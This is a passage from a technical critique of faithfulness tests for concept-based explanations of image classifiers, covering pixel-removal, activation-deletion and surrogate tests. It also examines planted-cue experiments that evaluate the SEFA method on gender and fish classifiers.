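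This result applies especially to concepts, because they tend to occupy compact regions. Erasing hair from every photograph might lower a retrained network's accuracy mainly because hair forms one large patch. The right comparison is with erasing other patches of similar size and shape, rather than scattered random pixels.

### A fill that is harder to notice

Retraining also introduces a problem, because a network can learn from the outline of the masked region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object as important, so the test masks it, but a retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the mask. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good explanation gets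 a poor score.

They measured how much the outlines reveal in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network on the masks without the photographs' pixels. With masks from one saliency method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the filled area harder to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four that share an edge with it by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Some of the neighbours are usually missing too, so ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together and then adds a little noise.

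Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. With retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new fill. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15. ROAD therefore tests the original network without retraining it, which removes the main objection to ROAR. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

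These correlations show that versions of the test agree with one another, which they could do without identifying what a network relies on. When Song and colleagues tested their blurred maps with ROAD, the scores improved in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons, so ROAD also gives better scores to compact masks.

Averaging neighbouring pixels also works less well for erased concepts than for scattered pixels. Pixels in the middle of a large erased area have no original neighbours to average, so the fill becomes a smooth blend of the colours around the edge. A head of hair against grey pavement would become a smudge of mostly grey and skin tones. The fill would still look unlike a photograph, and if the classifier relied on grey, the fill would still affect its prediction.

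### Leaving pixels out, or correcting the output

A vision transformer can classify an image with some of its patches left out entirely. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer mostly kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. When they repeated their comparison of four explanations on this model, the test could now tell good explanations from bad ones. Removing the regions identified in the model's own explanation changed its predictions fastest, followed by the regions from a second transformer of the same design. Removing the regions from the ResNet's explanation or random regions had little effect.

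This doesn't help with a convolutional network such as Inception-V3, which needs a complete rectangle of pixels. For a ResNet, Jain and colleagues got a similar improvement by blacking out a random half of the squares in each image during training. Unlike ROAR, this method takes only one round of retraining to test all the explanations. But it still produces a different network, so it suits people who plan their tests before training.

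Sridhar and colleagues leave the network as it is and correct its output. Their method, MCal, takes the logits $z$ for a masked image and computes new ones:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

MCal fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that predictions for masked images match those for the intact images as closely as possible. The correction made LIME's explanations of a brain-scan classifier more accurate by a standard measure. But a tester shouldn't fit MCal to images that lack the concept of interest, because the correction would then hide the effect that the test is meant to measure. Sridhar and colleagues fit it to random masks, which avoids most of this risk.

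A simpler correction is to subtract the average effect of grey patches of the same size in random places. In the made-up case above, a random patch covering 20% of the photograph would turn 14% of it grey on average, since the other 6% was already grey. If we ignore patches that fall on hair, this raises $d$ by 0.7. After subtracting 0.7, $d$ is −0.2 for the man with his coat painted over, so he is correctly labelled "male" again. It is also −0.2 for the woman with her hair painted over, which matches the result of a real haircut. The correction works so well here because grey has a simple, additive effect in the example, which may not be true in real networks.

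### Realistic edits

Even filling an erased region perfectly wouldn't separate the concepts it contains. Erasing someone's hair removes its length, colour and texture together, so the result can't show which of them mattered. Testing length requires an image of the same person with shorter hair and everything else as similar as possible. Generative models can produce such images, known as counterfactuals.

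Much of the work on counterfactuals starts from the classifier instead of a named concept. The method in *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* encodes a photograph as a compact set of numbers, adjusts them until the classifier changes its prediction, and decodes the result into a new image. It uses the first round of adjustments to find where changes have the most influence, then builds a mask that confines the second round to those areas.

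The method's edits are often easy to name. It added stripes to turn a sorrel horse into a zebra, and added or removed wrinkles to make a face look older or younger to a classifier. These edits suggest features that the classifier responds to, but a changed prediction is weak evidence that the visible change caused it. In a test on 100 images of zebras and sorrels, adjusting the pixels directly changed 99% of the predictions, the same share as the full method, but left artefacts that didn't correspond to anything meaningful.

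To check that little else has changed, the method produces a map of the differences between the edited image and the original. It first passes the original through the same encoder and decoder, so the map doesn't include changes that the encoding itself causes. Another score measures how sparse the edit is. In the zebra test, the mask raised this score from 0.56 to 0.81.

Some edits were still not very realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, the method's edits of smiles in celebrity portraits scored 9.8. RCSB, a 2025 method that also restricts edits to a region, scored 3.0. Both methods changed nearly all the predictions, so the share of changed predictions is a poor guide to how realistic the edits are. If an edit is unrealistic, the network may again be responding to flaws in the image.

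A difference map shows where an image changed, but not which concepts changed there. If an editor lengthens someone's hair and also darkens it, both changes fall in the same area. The editor may also change features that tend to accompany long hair in its training data, such as make-up or jaw shape. Some side effects are unavoidable, since longer hair covers more of the ears and background.

Testing a named concept therefore takes more than a difference map. One could ask people to rate the other concepts in each pair of images without telling them which image was edited, or make control edits, such as recolouring the hair without changing its length, to see whether they have the same effect. Backgrounds are easier to test when the image consists of separate layers. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, one can put the same cut-out bird on a different background.

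### What a result permits

If editing an image or removing part of it changes the output, the classifier relies on something that the change affected. To show that it relies on the concept, one also has to show that a similar change to something irrelevant has less effect. For a removal, one could erase other regions of the same size and shape and repeat the test with several fill colours. If the concept is "grey", at least one fill colour should be far from grey.

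A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another cue may have been enough to support the prediction. The table shows how removing or adding a cue affects the predictions of three made-up classifiers. The removals start from images with both cues, and the additions from images with neither.

| Rule for predicting "female" | Remove hair cue | Remove background cue | Remove both | Add hair cue | Add background cue |
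|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair cue present | Changes | No change | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Either cue present | No change | No change | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Both cues present | Changes | Changes | Changes | No change | No change |

In the second row, only removing the cues together or adding them separately shows that the classifier relies on both. In the third row, adding cues gives the misleading results, so it is worth running both kinds of test, as Ghorbani and colleagues did.

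Removing concepts in a fixed order, as in the ACE test, can give a misleading measure of how much each one matters. For the classifier in the second row, whichever cue was removed first would seem useless, and the other would seem to account for the whole prediction. Trying both orders exposes the problem, but a full set of 25 clusters has 300 pairs and more than 33 million possible combinations, which is too many to test.

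Redundancy affects ROAR too, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed. Hooker and colleagues knew this, so they removed pixels in several stages to reveal any sudden drop. Their result with 90% of the pixels missing suggests that photographs contain a lot of redundancy, but it doesn't show how much of it any one network uses.

Removing two concepts together has the drawback of leaving a larger hole to fill. Realistic edits avoid the hole, but two edits can introduce more side effects than one. The classifier probably doesn't rely on a concept in the kind of images tested if its predictions and logits both stay the same in three tests: altering the concept alone, altering it together with its likely substitutes, and adding it to images that lack it. A single removal that leaves the prediction unchanged is much weaker evidence.

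## Does removing a concept inside the network show that it matters?

One can edit the activations in one layer instead of erasing pixels, then run the later layers on the edited activations. This leaves no hole in the photograph to fill. But it requires a way to split the activations into concepts, and the result can be no more reliable than that split.

### Activations as a sum of concepts

ACE puts each segment into one cluster, so a fragment that shows both hair and pavement has to count as one or the other. ICE (2021), a successor to ACE, replaced the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as a mixture of several concepts. *CRAFT* (2023), by Fel, Picard and colleagues, applies the same technique to crops of photographs. Crops need no grey fill, and many networks are trained on cropped images anyway.

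Let $A$ be a table of activations with one row per crop. The factorisation looks for two smaller tables, $U$ and $W$, that contain no negative numbers and whose product is as close to $A$ as possible:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^\top\|^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose the direction for hair is $(2, 0, 1)$ and the direction for pavement is $(0, 3, 1)$. A crop with activations $(4, 3, 3)$ then contains two units of hair and one of pavement. To delete hair, we change its coefficient from 2 to 0 and pass the result, $(0, 3, 1)$, to the next layer.

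Sparse autoencoders do the same job with a small trained network. For activations $x$, the autoencoder computes coefficients $u$ and then rebuilds the activations from them:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(Gx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = uV$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $V$ is a concept direction. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most coefficients at zero. ICE and CRAFT find separate concepts for each class, whereas a single autoencoder covers all classes and may have thousands of concepts.

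### Which concept to delete first

A deletion test needs an order, and ICE takes its order from TCAV scores. Fel and colleagues object in *CRAFT* that gradients are noisy, especially in layers far from the output. They multiply the coefficients by random amounts many times and see how much the output $y$ varies. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(y \mid m_{-i})\big]}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

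where $m_{-i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ can still vary.

This handles redundant cues better than single removals do. In a photograph with both long hair and a grey background, either cue is enough for the made-up classifier. Switching each cue off at random half the time gives both an index of 2/3. The two indices sum to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the cues. However, the index has no sign, so a concept that lowers the "female" logit can score as high as one that raises it.

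When Fel and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their Sobol indices, the class logit fell faster than when they ordered them by TCAV scores. Some of this advantage is expected, because the Sobol index measures the effect of varying the same coefficients that the test sets to zero.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows accuracy as one removes more and more concepts, starting with the most important. An insertion curve starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts in the same order. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, turn each curve into a score. With $a_k$ for the accuracy after $k$ of the $r$ concepts, the scores are

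$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{r+1}\sum_{k=1}^{r}(a_0 - a_k), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{r}\int_0^r a_k\,dk$$

Higher is better for both. The made-up table below follows four concepts in the right order and in the reverse order.

| Test | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, right order | 100% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Deletion, reverse order | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 0% | 0.30 |
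| Insertion, right order | 0% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Insertion, reverse order | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 100% | 0.25 |

Even the worst possible order scores 0.30 on deletion, because every order ends with everything removed. So this test, like the pixel test, needs a random order for comparison.

The deletion score also depends on the number of classes. Once all the coefficients are zero, the last layer receives the same input for every photograph, so it always predicts the same class. With four equally common classes, accuracy then ends at 25% rather than near zero, which lowers the score. This may be why FACE scored 0.891 on ImageNet but only 0.635 on a four-class set of celebrity portraits, although Bhusal and colleagues suggest instead that the network needs fewer features for four classes. The problem would be worse for a gender classifier. On photographs of women alone, its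 accuracy would end at either 0% or 100%, depending on which class the last layer's constants favour.

### What FACE adds, and how ACE compares

Activations that look almost right can still produce the wrong output. If the factorisation gets one activation wrong by 0.1 and the last layer multiplies it by 20, the logit moves by 2. Bhusal and colleagues rebuilt the activations of images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. With CRAFT's concepts, the network recognised only 40% of the trains. FACE therefore adds a second term to the factorisation:

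$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^\top\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$ from the original activations, and $q_k$ is the probability it assigns from the rebuilt ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the match between these probabilities counts. With FACE's concepts, the network kept all its correct predictions.

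In an appendix, Bhusal and colleagues also scored ACE on ten ImageNet classes and five classes from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.577 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.894 |

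The paper's conclusion that ACE did substantially worse than the factorisation methods holds for insertion, but on deletion ACE beat ICE for ImageNet and was not far behind it for COCO.

The insertion test is hardly fair to ACE. Factorisation methods choose their directions so that the sum rebuilds the activations, and FACE also fits the network's predictions. ACE discards most of its segments, so there is no reason to expect its clusters to rebuild the activations. A low insertion score shows that the clusters leave a lot out, but the network may still rely on what they contain. The deletion scores are more relevant, but Bhusal and colleagues don't explain how they deleted a cluster of segments from a layer's activations, and the result depends heavily on how this is done. The pixel test by Grobrügge and colleagues is stronger evidence against ACE's ranking, which did about as well as a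 random order when they added concepts.

It is also unclear how much of FACE's advantage comes from the new term. On ImageNet, Bhusal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-5}$. In their sweep of weights, the average mismatch in predictions was 0.302 both at that value and at $10^{-25}$, where the term can have had practically no effect. The starting values for $U$ and $W$ mattered far more. For the class "golf", replacing random starting values with ones computed from $A$ raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. The form of the term does seem to make some difference, however, since the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.891 to 0.824 when they compared logits instead of probabilities.

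One of their examples resembles the disagreement between SEFA and ACE. They trained a network to sort portraits by whether the person had black, blond or grey hair or wore a hat. For "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies on facial features. It might, since grey hair is more common with older faces. But FACE's better average score doesn't show what any one direction represents. Recolouring the hair in those portraits would be a more direct test.

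### Predicting the output from the concepts

A surrogate test leaves the activations alone and checks how well the concepts predict the classifier's output. Yeh and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind in 2020 and called it completeness. As Kumar and Ahuja describe it, the measure is

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{a_s - a_r}{a_f - a_r}$$

where $a_s$ is the surrogate's accuracy, $a_f$ is the classifier's and $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing. If a surrogate for Soilis's classifier reached 71% accuracy, compared with the classifier's own 76.25%, its completeness would be 21/26.25, or 0.80.

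Yeh and colleagues trained a small network to rebuild the activations from the concept scores, then passed the result through the classifier's last layer to get predictions. Kumar and Ahuja object that the surrogate should stand for the reasoning a person has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction, and nobody can carry out a calculation with a million trained parameters. ICE's own measure also rebuilds the activations first. Neither measure uses the importance scores that the explanation shows to people, so neither penalizes wrong ones. Both also check only one class for each image and ignore errors in the others.

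Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF, simply multiplies each concept's presence by its importance and adds up the results. If $P_{i,k}(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$ in the activations $h$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, the predicted logit is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,P_{i,k}(h)$$

This has the same form as the last layer of most classifiers, which multiplies the activations by a set of weights $f_i$ for each class. SURF therefore has no parameters to train. It measures the average error in the logits and, separately, half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities. If a gender classifier gives "female" a probability of 0.9 and the surrogate gives it 0.6, the error in probability is 0.3, even though both predict "female".

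To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose correct ranking they knew in advance, for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs in 101 classes. The first used the last layer's own weights, so it was perfect. The second kept the directions of those weights but had random importances, and the third was entirely random. The table shows each explanation's error in probability.

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
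|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| Completeness surrogate | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure did not detect the random importances, and the completeness surrogate did best with random concepts. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, but it barely separated the one with correct directions and random importances from the one with nothing correct. With random importances, the surrogate still predicted the network's class 97.5% of the time. These importances lay between 0 and 1, so they probably shrank the logits and spread the probability over all 101 classes. A large SURF error can therefore mean that an explanation has the right concepts but on the wrong scale.

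### Which methods failed

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods, allowing each five concepts per class. They did not include ACE. They also repeated the test on Inception-V3, the design that Soilis used.

| Method | Error, ResNet-50 | Error, Inception-V3 | Same class predicted, Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 0.226 | 72.0% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | not tested | not tested |
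| MCD | 0.426 | 0.327 | 89.1% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 0.595 | 50.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 0.652 | 8.4% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 0.754 | 9.7% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.847 | 1.5% |

Yeh and colleagues proposed ConceptSHAP along with completeness, MCD is the predecessor of HU-MCD, and CDISCO finds its directions with a different kind of factorisation. On the ResNet-50, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP scored about the same as the random explanation. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, and even the sparse autoencoder's error of 0.195 is large for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

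The test closest to a gender classifier used a network that predicts yes-or-no attributes of celebrity portraits. MCD's surrogate reached 96.6% accuracy on the attributes, and the sparse autoencoder's reached 81.9%. ConceptSHAP and CDISCO were near the 50% expected from guessing, and CRAFT was at 19.6%.

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the failures. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so those concepts describe other images badly. Most also don't choose their concepts to reproduce the logits. The units of the importance scores probably matter too. ICE uses TCAV scores, which are shares of images, and CRAFT uses shares of variance. Neither measures how far a concept moves a logit, so multiplying by them gives poor predictions even if the ranking is correct. The deletion tests by Bhusal and colleagues use only the ranking, while SURF depends on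 the sizes of the scores, which may explain why CRAFT clearly beat ICE in those tests but had the larger error in probability here.

Adding concepts did little to make explanations from CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE more faithful. These methods improved slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, whereas Grobrügge and colleagues had found it better in a deletion test.

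SURF applies only to the last layer, after which the remaining calculation is linear. ACE's concepts come from an earlier layer, mixed_8, so scoring ACE with SURF would require either finding its concepts again in the last layer or approximating the calculation between the two layers.

### What else a direction carries

Deleting a direction shows that it matters, but a direction can contain more than its name suggests. In the made-up collection of 1,000 photographs, 475 of the 500 with long hair also have a grey background. Because of this overlap, a factorisation of those 500 could describe hair and background with a single direction, and deleting it would remove both. Someone who saw that direction's strongest examples might call it "long hair" and conclude that the network relies on hair, even if it used only the background.

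Small crops reduce this problem, as ACE's segments do. But Bhusal and colleagues got better scores with patches of more than 60 pixels and chose 64. A patch that size would cover 73% of one of Soilis's 75-by-75-pixel photographs. The opposite problem occurs if a factorisation spreads "grey" over separate directions for pavement, shirts and walls, because deleting any one of them might change little even if the network relied strongly on grey.

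The edited activations may also be ones no photograph would produce. Kumar and Ahuja raise this objection to deletions inside the network as well as to erased pixels. But zero is a more natural value for a missing concept than grey is for a missing pixel, because crops without hair should already have a hair coefficient near zero. The risk grows with the number of concepts removed, and an insertion test starts from activations that are entirely zero. A safer test would replace the coefficient with one from another photograph and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

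A surrogate test avoids edited activations, but a perfect score doesn't make an explanation informative. In Kumar and Ahuja's perfect explanation, each class has one concept, whose direction is $f_i/\|f_i\|$ and whose importance is $\|f_i\|$. For a gender classifier, this means that the network predicts "female" when the activations point in the "female" direction. SURF would give this explanation an error of zero, although it contains nothing a person could name. Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF scores with a study of whether people can interpret the concepts.

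### Building the concepts into the network

Another response is to make the classifier compute its output from the concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and passes only the reconstructed activations to the later layers. The autoencoders have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, at most 32 of which are active at any position in the image. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3%.

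The rest of the network consists of B-cos layers, which have no constants. Each unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length one, then scales the result by how closely the two align:

$$\text{output} = (\hat{w} \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat{w}, x)|^{B-1}$$

For a given image, one can treat the scaling factors as fixed numbers, so the calculation becomes a weighted sum and each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one example, the concept "yellow" supplied 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". Because all classes share the same concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could also examine why the network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball". Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits.

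Deleting concepts in order of their contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by Sobol indices or gradients. In one early layer, removing only a few concepts destroyed most of the accuracy, because those concepts contributed to every decision. Such concepts matter to the network but don't explain why it predicted one class rather than another.

However, a network can rely on a concept that contributes nothing to its output. For example, a B-cos unit with $B = 2$ and weights $(1, 0)$ might receive two concepts as inputs, with values 3 and 4. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, all of which comes from the first concept. Deleting the second concept raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The unit therefore relies on the second concept, even though the contributions add up correctly without it. Deletion tests are still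 necessary for a network like FaCT for this reason.

The concepts also have no names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried an automatic labelling tool on the concepts from the basketball photograph and picked the best of its top three suggestions. This produced "jerseys" and "balls", but the best name for the concept of limbs was "flexible". FaCT explains only networks built in this way, so Soilis would have had to train a different gender classifier to use it.

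### From SEFA's words to a direction

SEFA produces descriptions such as "long hair", which a person writes for a highlighted area of a photograph. These descriptions can't be set to zero inside the network, so a deletion test would first require finding a direction in the network's activations for each one.

People would have to label a set of photographs for every feature under test, including the parts that no saliency map highlighted. If a description doesn't mention long hair, the person may have long hair that simply wasn't highlighted. One could then compute a pattern-based CAV, the difference between the average activations with and without long hair, and scale it to length one. Both groups should contain equal shares of grey backgrounds. With $v$ for this direction and $m$ for the average of $h \cdot v$ in photographs without long hair, the edited activations are

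$$h' = h - (h \cdot v - m)\,v$$

This moves a photograph to the level typical of short hair instead of to zero. Because the labels apply to whole photographs, the test could cover hair length, which ACE's stretched segments can hardly represent.

A surrogate test does not need directions, because the labels can serve as the concepts. It does need importances, and SEFA supplies only values of Cramér's V, which have no sign and are not in logit units. One could take each feature's sign from the class it is associated with and fit a single scaling factor. Fitting a separate weight for every feature would probably predict the output better, but it would test the new weights instead of SEFA's ranking.

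A surrogate can look almost perfect even when it gives an irrelevant concept nearly as much weight as the one the classifier uses. Consider the made-up classifier that uses only hair length. Hair has a V of 1 and a grey background has a V of 0.90, so the surrogate's total is 1.90 when both point to "female" and 0.10 when only the hair does. It therefore predicts the right class for all 1,000 photographs. Suppose the classifier's logit difference is always +1 or −1, and one scales the surrogate to match it when the cues agree. The error is then zero on 950 photographs and about 0.95 on the other 50, which averages to about 0.05. To detect the mistake, one would have to report the error separately for the photographs in which the cues disagree.

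## Did SEFA find the cues planted in its test classifiers?

A planted-cue test starts by fine-tuning a network on images in which a chosen cue predicts the class. If the network learns to use the cue, a faithful explanation should name it. Soilis ran this test on SEFA, which makes a saliency map for each photograph, has a person describe the highlighted areas, and ranks the descriptions by their association with the predicted class. He fine-tuned six networks, four on photographs with text stamped on them and two on photographs in which the viewpoint or the background predicted the class.

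### Four kinds of stamp

Soilis stamped the text on his gender photographs and fine-tuned a separate Inception-V3 on each version. All four networks classified at least 98.98% of their test images correctly. An annotator then described the saliency maps for 200 random test images per network. The last column of the table gives some of the highest values of Cramér's V.

| Network | Women's photographs | Men's photographs | Features found (V) |
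|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Date | Date and time | hour (0.93), minute (0.93) |
| Colour | White date | Yellow date | yellow (0.94), white (0.83) |
| City | Half: date. Half: date, time and city name | Half: date and time. Half: date and city name | city without hour (0.46), city with hour (0.45) |
| Colour and time | Half: white date. Half: yellow date and time | Half: yellow date. Half: white date and time | yellow hour (0.60), white minute (0.53) |

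In the last two designs, no single part of the stamp predicts the class. Half the women's photographs and half the men's have a city name, and half of each have a time, so the network has to combine the two. Testing "city" and "hour" separately on complete descriptions of the stamps would give a V of about zero for each, even though the network needs both. SEFA can test combinations, but ACE has no equivalent.

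The lower values for these two networks don't mean weaker reliance. Suppose the classes are equally common, and a feature appears in a share $p$ of one class and never in the other. Then

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{p}{2-p}}$$

A combination that appears in half of one class can therefore reach only 0.58. The 0.60 for "yellow hour" is at that maximum, allowing for an uneven sample, and the city network's 0.46 is about four-fifths of it. Both networks were almost always right, so the difference between 0.46 and the 0.93 for "hour" doesn't mean that the city network relied only half as much on its stamps.

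### A cue that consists of something missing

For the time network, Soilis expected SEFA to report a date for women and a time for men. SEFA found the time, but the best sign of the date was "day", which ranked 39th with a V of 0.24. The maps of women's photographs often left the date unmarked and seemed to highlight the place where the men's photographs had a time. Soilis therefore suspected that the network relied only on whether a time was present.

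This makes sense, because the men's stamps included a date too. Only the time distinguished the classes, so the correct explanation for "female" was that the stamp had no time. A saliency map shows where a change would affect the prediction, so it can mark an empty area where adding digits would have that effect. But annotators describe what they see, and in that area they might see a shirt or some pavement.

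The V of 0.24 for "day" may not reflect an association with women. "Hour" and "day" together had a V of 0.63. Only men's photographs had an hour, so by the formula above the annotator must have recorded a day in about 57% of them. A V of 0.24 for "day" would then require it to appear in the descriptions of either about a third or about 80% of the women's photographs. A third is more consistent with the maps often missing the women's dates, and it would mean that "day" was weakly associated with men.

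Soilis repeated the analysis with a NOT operator, which adds the absence of each feature as a separate feature. "NOT hour" and "NOT minute" both scored 0.93. These features describe the cue for "female", but their scores aren't new evidence. Swapping "present" and "absent" leaves V unchanged, so "NOT hour" must have the same V as "hour". The operator is more useful in the city network, where it creates combinations that the plain features can't express, such as a city name without an hour.

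The same ambiguity affects the ordinary gender classifier. SEFA identified long hair as a cue for women and short hair as a cue for men, but the network might respond only to long hair and classify everyone else as male.

### Features that nobody planted

The planted cues scored highest, but other features also scored well. In the colour network, "shirt" had a V of 0.62. Long hair had a V of 0.58 in the ordinary gender classifier, and that score is SEFA's main evidence that hair length matters there. "Day" scored 0.45 and "month" 0.41 in the colour network, although every stamp in that experiment contained both. In the time network, "short hair" scored 0.28 and "long hair" 0.24, so hair scored as high as the planted date or slightly higher.

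Uneven saliency maps probably explain most of this. SEFA counts a feature only if it appears in a description of a highlighted area. If the maps highlight the whole date in men's photographs but only part of it in women's, "day" will be associated with men even though it is in every photograph. A shirt may also enter the descriptions because it is next to a brightly highlighted stamp. The hair values could also reflect some remaining reliance on hair, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

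Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, presented a revised version of the method, called SECA, with the same stamp experiments. They conclude that SECA identified all the planted biases, and they say that possibly irrelevant concepts always had a V below 0.2. Both this paper and the thesis use 0.2 as the cut-off below which a feature is likely to be noise. In the thesis's full results, however, "shirt" has a V well above 0.2, which contradicts the second claim unless the colour network really did rely on shirts.

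### Did the networks use the stamps?

The networks almost certainly learned to use the stamps, because their accuracy was more than 22 percentage points higher than the ordinary gender classifier's 76.25%. Balayn and colleagues check this with training accuracy, which is weaker evidence because a network can also score well by memorising its training images.

However, accuracy doesn't show which property of the stamp the network used. A date with a time is longer than a date alone, so the time network could have relied on the length of the text. "Hour" is an annotator's name for a group of digits, and the network may not have used the digits themselves.

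Changing the stamps on the test images would help show what the network used. If one swapped the stamps between the men's and women's photographs, a network that used only the stamps would get about 99% of the labels wrong, while one that used only the people would be as accurate as before. If the network used both, the person outweighed the stamp in the photographs it still labelled correctly. Replacing the time with the same number of random letters would test whether digits mattered.

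Removing the stamps altogether would test the explanation based on absence. If that explanation is right, the time network should call almost everyone in the unstamped photographs female, because those photographs show no time. It should not do so if it needs to see a date before answering "female". Neither the thesis nor the 2021 paper reports any of these tests.

The stamps match the labels perfectly, and the networks' predictions match the labels almost perfectly. A person who ignored the saliency maps and noted only which photographs had a time would therefore find a V of nearly 1. SEFA's 0.93 could likewise come from the photographs, with the network contributing little more than its predicted labels.

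A control could rule this out by showing the stamped photographs to the ordinary gender classifier, which never learned about stamps. If the classifier ignored the stamps and made equally many mistakes on men and women, someone who described whole photographs would find a V of 0.53 between "hour" and its predictions. SEFA should give a much lower value, because the maps should not mark the stamps. If SEFA still gave a value near 0.5, its high scores for the planted stamps would be weak evidence of what the network used.

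### Men from the front, women from behind

The gender photographs come from the PA-100K collection, which also records whether each pedestrian is seen from the front, the back or the side. For his fifth network, Soilis kept only men seen from the front and women seen from behind. The network was right on 90.46% of its test images.

| Original classifier | V | Viewpoint classifier | V |
|---|---|---|---|
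| long hair (female) | 0.48 | hair (female) | 0.71 |
| short hair (male) | 0.43 | neck (male) | 0.61 |
| long hair and black hair (female) | 0.45 | long hair (female) | 0.51 |
| short hair and black hair (male) | 0.41 | cheek (male) | 0.48 |

These results fit the planted difference, since a view from behind shows mostly hair, while a view from the front also shows cheeks and necks. SEFA can't identify a viewpoint itself, because annotators can't draw a box around one, but it identified the things that a viewpoint reveals. According to Balayn and colleagues, plain "hair" wasn't a significant feature in the original classifier.

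However, the photographs changed along with the network. Cheeks now appeared only in photographs of men, so any network whose saliency maps covered people's heads would have produced an association between "cheek" and "male". The rise in accuracy is also harder to interpret than with the stamps. The network may have used the viewpoint, but long hair is easier to see from behind, so a network that still used hair length might also have done better on these photographs. Viewpoint also matched the labels perfectly, so a network that had fully learned to use it should have got more than 90% right, unless viewpoint is hard to recognise in a crop of 75 by 75 pixels.

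Here the swap would need no editing, because the photographs that Soilis left out include women seen from the front and men seen from behind. A network that relied on viewpoint would mislabel most of them, while one that relied on hair length would classify them reasonably well.

Balayn and colleagues also report a decision-tree analysis of the viewpoint network. A decision tree sorts photographs by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. The importances they list, including 0.275 for "long" and much lower values for "road", "neck" and "ear", match those that the thesis gives for the original classifier. The rows are probably under the wrong heading, so they are no evidence about viewpoint.

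### Fish and their backgrounds

The sixth network sorts three ImageNet classes: American lobster, great white shark and tench. Soilis noticed that the lobsters were usually on a dish, the sharks in the sea and the tench in someone's hands. He fine-tuned Inception-V3 on these three classes alone, without planting any cues, and expected it to learn the backgrounds. It reached 97.56% accuracy.

SEFA's two strongest features were still parts of animals, tench body (which the thesis calls trout) at 0.90 and lobster claw at 0.83. Blue water (0.71) and water (0.70) scored about the same as green, which probably came from grass, and beige, which probably came from people's hands and faces. Soilis considers that SEFA found the bias because half of the top ten features differed from those of the original Inception-V3, which he had not fine-tuned.

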